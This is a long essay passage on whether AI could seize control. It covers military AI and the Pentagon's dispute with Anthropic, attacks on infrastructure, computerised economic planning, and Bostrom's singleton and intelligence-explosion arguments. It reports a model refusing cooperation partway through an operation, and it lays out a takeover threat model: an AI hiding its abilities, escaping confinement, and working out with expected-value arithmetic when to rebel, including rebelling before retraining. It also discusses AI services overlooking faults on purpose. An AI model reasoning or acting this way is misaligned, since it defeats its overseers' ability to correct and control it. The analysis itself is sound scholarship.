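Rules for other weapons are looser. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, updated in 2023, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban weapons that select and attack targets without further human input.

In 2026 the Pentagon fought publicly over limits on military AI with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI systems weren't reliable enough to power such weapons, though he didn't reject them in principle. A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in using AI for either purpose but would not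 let a supplier set the limits. The talks collapsed, as did a contract that Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026) puts at $200 million.

On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) summarises the rulings. In August a district court in California found one designation invalid and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic has challenged the September ruling, and the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products.

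Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable. The court did not rule on whether autonomous weapons are a good idea. The government cited one agency where Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions, and a possible military operation that Anthropic had described as a breach of its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate partway through an operation. The majority accepted that the way Anthropic had trained the model was enough to justify this concern, and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that it did so even on the assumption that Anthropic couldn't access or alter the model after delivery.

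The Pentagon fears a machine that won't fire, the reverse of the fear in the films. Both fears have the same source, which is that training affects how every copy of a model behaves and the customer can't fully inspect its effects. An army that ran its drones, logistics and intelligence on one model would have a single point of failure, whether the hidden flaw was excessive caution or something worse. Switching to another supplier would replace one set of unknown dispositions with another, but using several suppliers would make it less likely that every system fails in the same way at the same time.

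### Power grids

On 23 December 2015, intruders took over control-room computers at three regional electricity companies in western and central Ukraine and switched off substations. Operators at one company watched the cursor move across the screen and couldn't regain control of it. About 225,000 customers lost power. Ukraine and the United States have attributed the attack to Russia.

The blackout lasted one to six hours, depending on the area. Staff ended it by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. But the attackers had also damaged the control equipment, and workers were still operating the breakers manually more than two months later, Kim Zetter reported in Wired in March 2016.

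The second attack came just before midnight on 17 December 2016, at a transmission substation north of Kyiv, and cut off about a fifth of the capital's electricity consumption at that hour. This time the attackers used software that could operate the switches automatically, a technical advance, but engineers changed to manual control and restored power in about 75 minutes. Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos argued in a 2019 reassessment that the attackers had probably hoped to cause lasting physical damage and failed.

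Both attacks took skilled people months to prepare, and both outages ended within a night because crews could drive out and restore power. In the terms used for the Natanz centrifuges and the hijacked airliner, the attackers commanded some switches for a few minutes and disabled part of the grid for a few hours, but never ran any of it.

Running a grid is much harder than attacking one because supply has to match demand at every moment. Operators forecast the evening peak, start and stop power stations, keep reserves in case one trips without warning, and arrange repairs after storms. Somebody also has to deliver the fuel and cut back the trees near the lines. Operators have to deal with every weakness every day, while an attacker needs to find only one. An AI would also need the grid to keep working, since data centres need electricity and their backup generators eventually run out of diesel.

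AI systems are getting better at cyberattacks that could disable infrastructure. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has built a seven-step simulated attack on an industrial control system. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), Folkerts, Payne and colleagues reported that the best models available in February 2026 completed between one and two steps on average, and never more than three. In April the institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview couldn't finish the exercise either, although it was the first model to complete a longer simulated attack on an office network. In May the institute reported that a newer version of the model had completed the industrial exercise in a minority of its attempts.

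Models went from completing three steps at best to completing the whole exercise in about three months, which is very fast, and newer models have come out since. The exercise was easier than a real attack in that the simulated networks had no defenders trying to remove the model, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that such abilities also exist outside simulations, though Hugging Face hosts AI models and doesn't run industrial equipment. Success in the institute's exercise also means disrupting a plant, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could keep one running through a cold week in January.

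### Transport and shared software

Transport has already failed on a large scale without any attacker. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that used its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters depended on many of them. Airlines around the world cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day.

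CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then many computers could no longer restart normally, and technicians had to repair them one at a time. Delta Air Lines needed about five days to recover and cancelled some 7,000 flights. It had working aircraft and willing pilots, but the software that matched crews to flights couldn't catch up with the disruption, so the airline didn't know where its pilots were.

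Each airline had bought a reputable security product for sensible reasons, but their separate choices unintentionally created a common weakness. An update channel like CrowdStrike's can reach millions of machines within minutes, so an AI trying to take over would want to control one. The accident showed how widely and quickly such a channel can disable computers. Using it to command 8.5 million computers in thousands of organisations, each with its own programs and staff, would be far more complicated.

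Waymo's driverless taxis are a smaller example. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire contributed to a blackout that cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and to many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on, some blocking traffic, and the company suspended its service until the next day.

Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company said afterwards that they had passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sent staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and the blackout produced so many requests at once that the staff fell behind. A human driver who is unsure at a junction makes the decision alone and holds up a few other cars at most, whereas thousands of requests from Waymo's cars went into one queue.

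People were the bottleneck in this case, so Waymo announced an update to make its cars less dependent on them. It would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This is probably the right fix for the traffic, but it also shows how human checks tend to disappear, even if nobody wants to hand control to machines. A company finds that a check is slow during a disruption and then reduces it for good reasons.

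### What protects these systems

Variety among systems is a strong protection against any single attacker, human or machine. The three Ukrainian companies used different control software, so the attackers had to learn each system separately. A machine trying to seize the world's grids, railways and armies would face the same problem thousands of times, with equipment of every age and a lot of undocumented wiring. AI might shorten this work, because a capable model can read manuals quickly and many copies can study different systems in parallel. Companies are also reducing the variety by buying standard products from a few large suppliers, because these are cheaper and, in normal operation, safer to run.

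Manual operation did the most to limit the harm in Ukraine. That was partly luck, because the grid still had equipment that people could operate by hand and staff who remembered how. Experts told Zetter that a similar attack in the United States could be harder to recover from, because many control systems there lacked a manual backup. Waymo's driverless cars also have a limited fallback, since a stalled car has no driver to get out and push it.

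Separation from outside networks also helps, though less than people tend to assume. The Natanz plant wasn't connected to the internet, and Stuxnet reached it anyway. In May 2021 criminals attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and drivers in several states queued for petrol. The pipeline's controls may have been separate enough to keep the intruders out, but the company could not run the pipeline without its office computers. Operators keep adding connections because remote monitoring saves money and often catches faults early, and because AI tools that manage equipment need live data from it.

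Nuclear weapons have the strongest version of all these protections, along with armed guards and staff whose job is to refuse unauthorised orders. Until 2019, part of the US nuclear command network still used eight-inch floppy disks, a technology few intruders would have known how to use. The military has since replaced them, and modernisation will bring in more software, probably including AI that helps to interpret warnings. Taxi fleets and office computers have the weakest protections, and a single mistake has already stopped such systems across a city or around the world. The systems that matter most to the Terminator scenario are therefore generally the hardest to take over, at least for now.

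A utility that wants its crews to be able to run substations by hand has to pay them to practise a skill they may not need for twenty years, while cancelling the practice would save money in next year's budget.

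## Running an economy from one computer network

An economy has to balance supply and demand for millions of products, while a power grid has to do it for only one. In Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), set in 2052, four computers called Machines, one for each region of the Earth, work out what every farm, mine and factory should produce. War and unemployment have ended. Then small things start to go wrong. A steel company produces too much, a canal falls behind schedule, and a mercury mine's output drops. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, suspects that members of an anti-Machine movement are trying to discredit the Machines by ignoring their instructions.

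Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, explains why that wouldn't work. If a manager habitually departs from a Machine's advice, the Machine treats this as data and adjusts its advice so that his disobedience produces the right answer. The mistakes must therefore be deliberate. The Machines have concluded that humanity would suffer without them, so each mistake has slightly reduced the influence of one of their opponents. Calvin can only infer this. The Machines were designed over ten rounds, in which each computer helped to calculate its successor, so no human can follow their reasoning any more.

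The Machines need no weapons, because managers follow their advice voluntarily and mostly benefit from it. Asimov doesn't explain how the Machines get accurate data from every workplace, or how they use it to find the best plan. Two governments later tried to manage real industries by computer and faced both problems.

### Glushkov's plan for the Soviet Union

Soviet planners allocated materials to factories using balance sheets worked out largely by hand. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) explains that when they made mistakes, a working factory could stand idle because it lacked one part. In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, who ran the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, proposed a national computer network to do the planners' job, known by its Russian initials as OGAS. A centre in Moscow would connect over telephone lines to as many as 200 regional centres, and through them to as many as 20,000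 terminals in factories and other workplaces. Glushkov also hoped that electronic receipts would eventually replace money.

The idea alarmed officials in Washington. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, warned in a memo that self-teaching computers might be managing whole Soviet industries by 1970. Progress was slower than that. Gerovitch (2008), in *InterNyet*, traces how Soviet agencies circulated, debated and rewrote the network proposals.

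Cost was one obstacle. New East Digital Archive puts it at 20 billion roubles, with some 300,000 operators. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* says over a trillion dollars in today's money, which looks too high. At the official 1970 exchange rate, 20 billion roubles would be worth less than $200 billion today, though no conversion means much for a currency that people couldn't freely exchange. Glushkov argued that the network would pay for itself several times over.

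He made his case to the Politburo on 1 October 1970, at the meeting described at the start of CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*. Vasily Garbuzov, the finance minister, opposed him. OGAS was to come under the Central Statistical Administration, a rival of Garbuzov's ministry. Garbuzov reportedly suggested using computers in henhouses instead, to switch lights and play music so that the hens would lay more. The Politburo refused to fund the national network and supported smaller local systems instead. Ministries built these for themselves, and many of the systems couldn't exchange data with one another.

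The ministries had good reason to resist OGAS because it threatened their information advantage. A ministry that knew more about its factories than Moscow did could hide spare capacity and bargain for easier targets. Santos Junior (2024), in *A Internyet comunista*, also points to strong opposition from ministries. The historian Benjamin Peters blames unregulated competition among self-interested institutions, and the MIT Press Bookstore summary of his book describes Soviet socialists behaving like capitalists.

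So OGAS never tested whether one network could run an economy. It would probably have worked badly at first, because the people entering the figures had reasons to falsify them. *Optimizing things in the USSR* describes a Soviet researcher who complained of spending 90% of his time cleaning data and 10% on modelling.

### Chile's telex network

Chile got further with much less equipment. Salvador Allende's socialist government was nationalising companies faster than it could find people to manage them, and in 1971 it hired Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, to help. Beer's Project Cybersyn combined a network of telex machines (typewriters that send text over a wire), statistical software, a simulator of the economy, and an operations room.

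Each day, factories were supposed to telex a few numbers to Santiago, such as their stocks of raw materials and how many workers were absent. A single mainframe computer compared these with their normal range. If a number fell outside its range, the system alerted the factory first, and alerted the government only if the factory didn't fix the problem in time. Beer intended this to protect managers' independence. The software never calculated what each factory should produce, although Cosmos Institute presents Cybersyn as an attempt to replace the market with a computer.

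The operations room had seven swivel chairs with armrest buttons that called up charts on the walls. It looked like the bridge of a spaceship, but designers had to draw the charts by hand, and the government never used the room to manage the economy.

The telex machines did prove useful in October 1972, when truck owners, with support from business associations and the CIA, went on strike to bring the government down. Some 40,000 drivers were on strike. Officials used the network to find out which roads were open and where food and fuel were running short, and to direct about 200 trucks whose drivers were still working. This helped the government survive, but the strike ended only in November, after Allende had brought military officers into his cabinet.

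During the strike, people helped by telling each other what they could see, while the statistical software contributed little. A few hundred trucks could keep essential goods moving, but they did not replace the country's normal transport. By May 1973, only about a quarter of the nationalised companies had even partly joined the system. The military coup that September ended the project after about two years, too soon to show whether it could have improved production in normal times.

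### The size of the calculation

If a planner does get honest data, finding the best plan is a mathematical problem, and the standard tool for it is linear programming. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich invented an early version in 1939, after a plywood trust asked him how to divide work among its machines.

Take a workshop that makes tables and shelves. A table needs two hours of labour and one plank, and a shelf needs one hour and one plank. The workshop has 100 hours and 80 planks, and the planner values a table at 3 points and a shelf at 2. Writing *t* for tables and *s* for shelves, the problem is to:

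- maximise 3*t* + 2*s*
- with 2*t* + *s* ≤ 100 (hours)
- and *t* + *s* ≤ 80 (planks), where neither *t* nor *s* is negative.

Making only tables gives 50 tables and 150 points, while making only shelves gives 80 shelves and 160 points. The best plan is 20 tables and 60 shelves, which uses all the labour and wood and scores 180. One more plank, or one more hour of labour, would raise the best score by 1 point. Economists call these values shadow prices, and the planner can use them to decide whether it is worth buying wood or hiring somebody.

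A national plan has the same form, with millions of products and constraints. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Cosma Shalizi, 2012) examines how long a computer would take to solve it. The best methods Shalizi knew were guaranteed to finish in a number of steps roughly proportional to (*m* + *n*)^1.5 × *n*² × log(1/ε), where *n* is the number of variables, *m* the number of constraints and ε the error the planner will accept. If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of variables, the number of steps grows as *n*^3.5.

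| Variables multiplied by | Work multiplied by about |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11 |
| 10 | 3,200 |
| 1,000 | 32 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 billion billion |

The economist Alec Nove reported that the Soviet Union had 12 million distinct products in 1983, down to types of ball bearing. A 2012 desktop computer could solve a problem with that many variables in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumes one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan has to count the same coat in different places as different products. With only 1,000 locations, there are 12 billion variables, and the problem that took one second would take about 1,000 years. Letting factories trade at the right prices doesn't avoid the work, because calculating those prices is as hard as calculating the plan.

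A computer 1,000 times faster lets a planner handle only about seven times as many variables in the same time. Even so, today's supercomputers could probably finish the thousand-year calculation far sooner. The largest do over 10^18 operations a second, roughly ten million times as many as a good desktop of 2012. If the work divided perfectly among their processors, which it wouldn't, 1,000 years would shrink to about an hour, or to about a week if the original problem took three minutes instead of one second.

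Algorithms have improved too. In 2019 Cohen, Lee and Song published a method whose work grows roughly as *n* to the power 2.37. Doubling the variables then multiplies the work by about 5, and a thousandfold increase multiplies it by about 13 million instead of 32 billion. This is a theoretical guarantee, not usable software, but practical solvers can also exploit the fact that most products don't depend directly on one another. A bakery needs flour and electricity, for example, but not ball bearings. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, who favour planning, emphasised this in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). Shalizi's formula is an upper limit for an arbitrary problem, and he acknowledges that an economy might have a structure that makes the problem easier, though he doubts it.

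His better point is that real economies aren't linear. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a pilot and a plane whether it carries two passengers or 200, so the planner can't schedule a tenth of a flight for a tenth of the cost. Problems with many such fixed costs can become intractable, and nobody has a fast general method for solving them exactly. Airlines and factories use approximate answers, and an AI could too, since no existing economy follows an optimal plan.

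The planner also can't work out how much a table is worth compared with a shelf just by using more computing power. In the workshop, the planner picked the values 3 and 2. A national planner would have to pick values for every product at every location, and people would disagree about them. A company avoids most of this difficulty because it can add up its profit in money, using prices set by other people's buying and selling.

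### Knowledge that never reaches the planner

This problem of values started what economists call the socialist calculation debate. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that without private ownership there would be no market prices for machines and materials, so planners couldn't tell which uses were wasteful. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could set and adjust prices. Lange later called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and expected a computer to solve the equations in under a second.

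Friedrich Hayek's objection, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), would hold even if Lange's computer worked. Hayek argued that nobody could collect all the facts the planner's equations need. Some of these facts are local and short-lived, such as which lorry is going home half empty this afternoon. Others are hard to put into words or enter on a form. Cosmos Institute gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong with a client's business from his posture and the rhythm of his speech.

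Other facts don't exist until somebody tries something. In 1979 Sony launched the Walkman although its own surveys suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that couldn't record. According to Cosmos Institute, no amount of data about what people said they wanted would have led to it, because people came to want it partly because it existed. The Daily Economy's *The Knowledge Socialists (Still) Can’t Calculate* similarly describes prices as guesses about value that people test by bargaining.

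Hayek also has admirers in the AI industry. The blogger DBx (2026), who thinks AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can, quotes the AI company Thinking Machines as arguing that productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately", and that greater intelligence at the centre won't fix this.

The lorry is the easiest of these cases for AI, because a tracker and a weight sensor can report the empty space without the driver explaining anything. The bank manager is a harder case, but Cosmos Institute acknowledges that Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who made unspoken knowledge famous, used driving as an example, and cars now drive themselves. It answers that driving is mostly physical, while lending depends on understanding people. One of its readers points out in a comment that predictions of the form "AI excels at X, but falters at Y" have often been wrong over the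 past decade.

The Walkman is the best case for markets, though a single decision-maker might also have produced it. Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, overruled the rest of his company to launch it after noticing that people took large stereos to the beach. A central AI could also make 10,000 of an unusual product and see whether anyone wanted it, but it would have no rivals. Sony's competitors were free to bet against Morita with their own money, and if he had been wrong, Sony would have lost money and stopped. A single planner can keep funding a mistake for decades, as Soviet planners often did.

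In The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025), Cass Sunstein argues that AI will struggle to forecast any system whose parts influence one another, and he doubts that it will soon predict even a coin flip. This would hurt a planner that had to fix everything five years ahead, but it matters less for one that can change the plan every hour, just as a thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather.

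### Does AI favour the centre?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) give the most developed reply to Hayek in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They build a mathematical model of a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés in a chain, and ask who should own the cafés. The model reproduces Hayek's conclusion when only the local manager can hold the local knowledge. She should then own the café, because ownership gives her the strongest reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes.

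They then suppose that AI can record what a manager knows and send it to headquarters. Central ownership is then certain to be more efficient if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. Here λ is how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together, and α is the share of that effort's value she could get without headquarters. If she could get a fifth of the value alone, α is 0.2, and joint direction has to make her extra effort more than 1.6 times as valuable to meet the condition.

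Headquarters also has to be able to process all this information. If it can coordinate only ten of 100 cafés, the same α of 0.2 raises the threshold for λ to about 12, which few businesses could reach. If AI lets it coordinate all 100, the threshold drops to about 1.2. Exceeding the threshold is sufficient but not necessary for central ownership to win.

Retail offers some support. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central staff decided what each shop would stock. The four largest firms' share of American retail has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. But most of this happened before modern AI, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that the trend may not predict what more powerful AI will do. They also mention that Anthropic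 let an AI model run a shop, which failed to make a profit.

AI can also spread knowledge outwards from the centre. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb points out that a café chain's headquarters has plenty of unspoken knowledge too, about marketing and suppliers, and that AI could give it to the owner of a single restaurant, who might then not need a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen but expect coordination to favour centralization where businesses depend heavily on one another. Much depends on who has access to the best AI, and Goldfarb thinks competition between several models would limit their developers' power.

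Goldfarb also doubts that a model of a firm can support conclusions about whole economies, which seems right. *Economic institutions of artificial intelligence* goes further and argues that AI doesn't make central planning viable for either states or firms. Walmart's success with central planning is evidence against the claim about firms. But Walmart can look up what a lorry or a tonne of sugar costs because thousands of other companies are trading them. If it owned everything, it would have to work out those values itself.

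### What a superintelligence could leave unplanned

These are all objections to having a single planner decide the output of everything. A superintelligence that took control could instead own the banks, power stations and chip plants and buy whatever else it needed. Governments already rule in a similar way. A finance minister can tax shoes without knowing how many brown pairs the country needs in each size. Keeping markets would let the AI use the lorry driver's knowledge without extracting it. But people would still have work, which they could withhold, so they wouldn't yet be redundant.

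A single AI could also put a copy of itself in every factory. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local even if AI makes all decisions, because signals take time to travel and contracts can't cover every surprise. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to make some decisions without waiting for instructions from Earth. Shalizi reaches a similar arrangement by considering the computation that planning requires. If planners cut the national planning problem into pieces small enough to solve and give each piece to its own processor, each processor ends up looking a lot like a firm.

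Copies that all wanted the same outcome would have little reason to lie to one another, which would give them a large advantage over Soviet ministries. Shalizi notes that mathematics has no good way to deal with managers who lie to the planner. If each copy cared mainly about its own factory, the AI would face its own version of Garbuzov. The economy would look decentralised in either case, but a single agent would clearly control it only if the copies shared a goal.

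The knowledge problem is a stronger objection to a fast takeover than to a slow one. Much of the knowledge needed to run a steelworks is in its workers' heads, so an AI that seized every steelworks would still need those workers the next day. It could learn from them over months or years, or build new plants that it understood from the start and run them with robots. Skynet starts a nuclear war 25 days after going online, which is too soon for it to have done either.

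An AI's goals also affect how much it has to know. Asimov's Machines had to solve the whole planning problem because they were trying to give billions of people what was good for them. A superintelligence that cared only about making more computers would still need a huge industry to supply electricity, chips, metals and the equipment to produce them, but that industry would have far fewer than 12 million products. It could compare plans simply by counting the computers each would produce. It would still have to experiment to find better ways of making computers, but it could ignore what people want now and which new products they will want once somebody invents them, which are the hardest facts for any planner to collect.

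## Bostrom's singleton and the argument that one system would win

A superintelligence that wanted nothing but computers would still have to deal with everyone who could stop it, including other AIs. Skynet never faces this problem because it has no rivals. The philosophical case for a single winner is that rivals wouldn't matter. According to this argument, progress becomes very fast once AI does most of the work of improving AI. A small lead would then grow into an enormous one, and whoever held it could stop everyone else from catching up.

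### The intelligence explosion

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

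Good opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good had come to suspect by 1998 that the word "survival" should be replaced with "extinction".

Good's argument doesn't settle how long each improvement would take. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom writes the rate of improvement as a fraction, with the effort and skill going into the system on top and the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance") underneath. While people do the work, the top of the fraction grows slowly. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system contributes more to its own improvement than people do, so the top grows with the system's ability. What happens next depends on the bottom. If the first doubling of ability after the crossover takes a year, the later ones go like this:

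| As ability doubles, further improvement becomes | Successive doublings take |
|---|---|
| twice as hard | 12, 24, 48 months |
| no harder | 12, 12, 12 months |
| half as hard | 12, 6, 3 months |

Only the last row shows an explosion in the dramatic sense. All its doublings would fit into two years, however many there were, so something physical, such as a shortage of chips, would have to stop them. In the first row, ability rises by only the same amount each year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has argued for an explosion since the 2000s, treats the size of these returns as an open problem.

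### What Bostrom means by a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gives the single decision-maker two main powers: preventing any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and controlling major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would qualify, but so would a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. A moral code could also qualify if everyone followed it and enforced it on one another.

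Bostrom thinks it "more likely true than not" that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. This is weak support for the Skynet scenario, because the prediction has no deadline and a world republic would fulfil it. His main evidence is the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. The recent part of that trend is mixed, since the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now, largely because empires broke up. Bostrom also expects better surveillance to help a singleton form and cryptography to hinder some kinds.

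Bostrom doesn't regard singletons as bad in themselves, since one could end arms races. But a bad singleton might last forever if its surveillance were good enough. Unlike a badly run country, it would have no neighbours to attract its people, give it ideas to copy or defeat it in a war.

*Superintelligence* connects this to AI through the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world against all opposition. Bostrom argues that whether anyone gets one depends largely on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If the change took hours or days, the first project to go through it would probably finish before a second began. If it took decades, several projects would probably go through it together. He thinks a change lasting months or years could have either result.

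The United States had roughly this kind of lead when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 49 months after the American test of July 1945, and the United States did not take over the world in that time. Perhaps it couldn't have, because its stockpile was small at first. Bostrom suggests that people might also hold back because they dislike gambling everything, are unsure what will work, and, in an organisation, have to persuade its other members. He argues that an AI might have none of these inhibitions. That seems fair for an AI built to maximise something, but it is less obvious for one trained on human writing, which could have picked up the same inhibitions.

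### Improving, hiding, acting

In Bostrom's takeover story, people build a "seed AI" that at first depends on them for most of its improvement. Once it becomes better than its programmers at designing AI, an intelligence explosion follows. Bostrom assumes that it gains other skills on the way, or uses its skill at AI design to build them. These skills include long-term planning, hacking, persuasion, technological research and making money.

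The AI then works out a plan in secret while pretending to be cooperative and perhaps less capable than it is. If its developers have confined it to one computer, it may persuade someone to release it or hack its way out, then quietly acquire money and computing power. It acts openly once it is strong enough that secrecy no longer helps, and by then it is too late to oppose it.

During the middle stage, the AI's good behaviour is not evidence that it will keep cooperating. Bostrom calls the switch from cooperation to attack the "treacherous turn". Suppose an AI would get 30% of what it wants by obeying people indefinitely, all of it by taking over successfully, and nothing if it tried and failed. When its chance of success is 5%, obeying is worth 0.3 and rebelling 0.05, so it obeys. When its chance rises to 60%, rebelling is worth 0.6, so it rebels. Its goals are the same throughout, but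 a test before the switch would show only good behaviour.

Waiting is risky for the AI too. Suppose its developers are about to retrain it, with a 95% chance of replacing its goals, and it could reach a 60% chance of a successful rebellion only after the retraining. Waiting would give it a 3% chance of achieving its current goals (0.05 × 0.6), so rebelling now with a 5% chance of success would be better. Developers who replace their models every few months might therefore see clumsy early attempts, which would be useful warnings. An AI that expected its successor to share its goals would have much less reason to hurry.

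A treacherous turn doesn't require deceit. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI wants to make its sponsor happy, and at first it does this by being helpful. Later it becomes clever enough to realize that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. The AI was sincere throughout, so checking it for lies would not have revealed the danger.

This account requires an AI that pursues a lasting goal across many tasks, which would give it the usual reasons to seek resources and avoid shutdown (instrumental convergence). The AI must also hide its abilities from developers who are looking for them. Current models can often tell a test from real use, which would help them do this, but they are much worse at hiding a plan for months while their developers read their written reasoning. The biggest requirement is that one AI gets far enough ahead of the others to take control.

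### What a lead is worth

If an AI's capability doubles every *T* months, and a rival on the same path is *L* months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*T*. With two weeks counted as half a month, some values are:

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every month | Every 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.1 | 1.4 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 64 | 4,096 |
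| 12 months | 2 | 8 | 4,096 | 17 million |

A system with a two-month lead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every two weeks. The gap therefore widens when progress speeds up for everyone, even if the leader does nothing clever.

But the follower always reaches the leader's present level in two months. Faster progress makes the leader stronger during those two months but doesn't give it more time to act. Two months is plenty of time to break into a rival's computers, but not nearly enough to build a chip plant. A leader that needed factories to win would probably run out of time, unless its head start also let it build them far faster than anyone can today.

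"Capability" also has no agreed unit. If one model can complete tasks 16 times as long as its rival can, it isn't necessarily 16 times as good at winning a conflict. Nobody has a measure that predicts which system would succeed in taking over the world, as chess ratings predict who will win at chess.

Theft is the simplest way for a lead to disappear. A model is a file, so a spy who copies it erases the developer's lead in models in a day, though the thief still needs chips to run it. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that it had delayed training a new model by over a month to better protect its weights.

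Rivals can learn from a leading developer without stealing its files. Staff change jobs, researchers publish, and rivals train their models on the leader's output. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares this to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. It puts Chinese developers about six or seven months behind the United States, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. With a four-month doubling, the American lead is a factor of about 3, and would otherwise be about 10. A company that kept its best models secret would give rivals less to copy. ChinaTalk argues that American companies might therefore keep their lead if they held back new models for six months, because Chinese companies would lose about six months of material to learn from.

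Computing power limits the leader as well. An AI that has an idea for a better AI still has to test it, and large tests occupy thousands of chips for weeks. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power the previous step took. An AI that had designed a successor needing ten times as many chips would have to buy, borrow or steal them, and rivals might notice.

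### Hanson and Drexler

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated this with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Hanson expects AI to bring very fast growth but doubts that one project would leave everyone else behind. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow far faster. The pioneers did well, but no one farm or factory outgrew the rest of the world, because others copied their methods and traded with them. Hanson sees innovation as an accumulation of many small improvements, most of which any one group has to get from others. A project with 1% of the world's research effort would need to be 99 times as productive as everyone else to match their combined output.

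Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was the human brain. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains and mostly the same genes, but chimpanzees have no share of the world economy. A modest change in design had an enormous effect, and the chimpanzees couldn't copy it. He also expected AIs with different designs to have trouble sharing what they learned. A small, unimportant team that found the right design might then become unstoppable without trading with anyone.

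Yudkowsky was right that one general method could learn chemistry, law and programming without a separate trick for each, but the evidence so far favours Hanson on whether there would be a single winner. Progress has taken huge amounts of computing power and data, several companies have advanced at a similar pace, and good ideas from one laboratory usually reach the others within months. Yudkowsky could answer that the debate was about what happens after AI takes over the research, which hasn't happened yet.

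Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, questions whether there would be a single agent at all. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes advanced AI as a collection of services. One service designs chips, another writes code, a third looks for faults in the code, and each stops when its limited job is done. AI research is also a set of such jobs, so automated services could make AI improve very quickly without any single system improving itself. People could get superhuman help with any task without building a machine that has plans of its own.

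The usual reply, which the writer Gwern Branwen made in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), is that customers will want agents, because a manager who has to approve every step of a job will lose business to one who lets the AI proceed without asking. AI companies now sell agents, and they train general models instead of thousands of narrow ones. Drexler's account still describes AI research fairly well, since AI contributes there mostly by doing limited jobs that people assign, but the same few models do most of those jobs. If those models shared a hidden goal, dividing the work into services would offer less protection than Drexler hoped, because the service that checks the code for faults might overlook them on purpose.

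### Rivals, alliances and bargains

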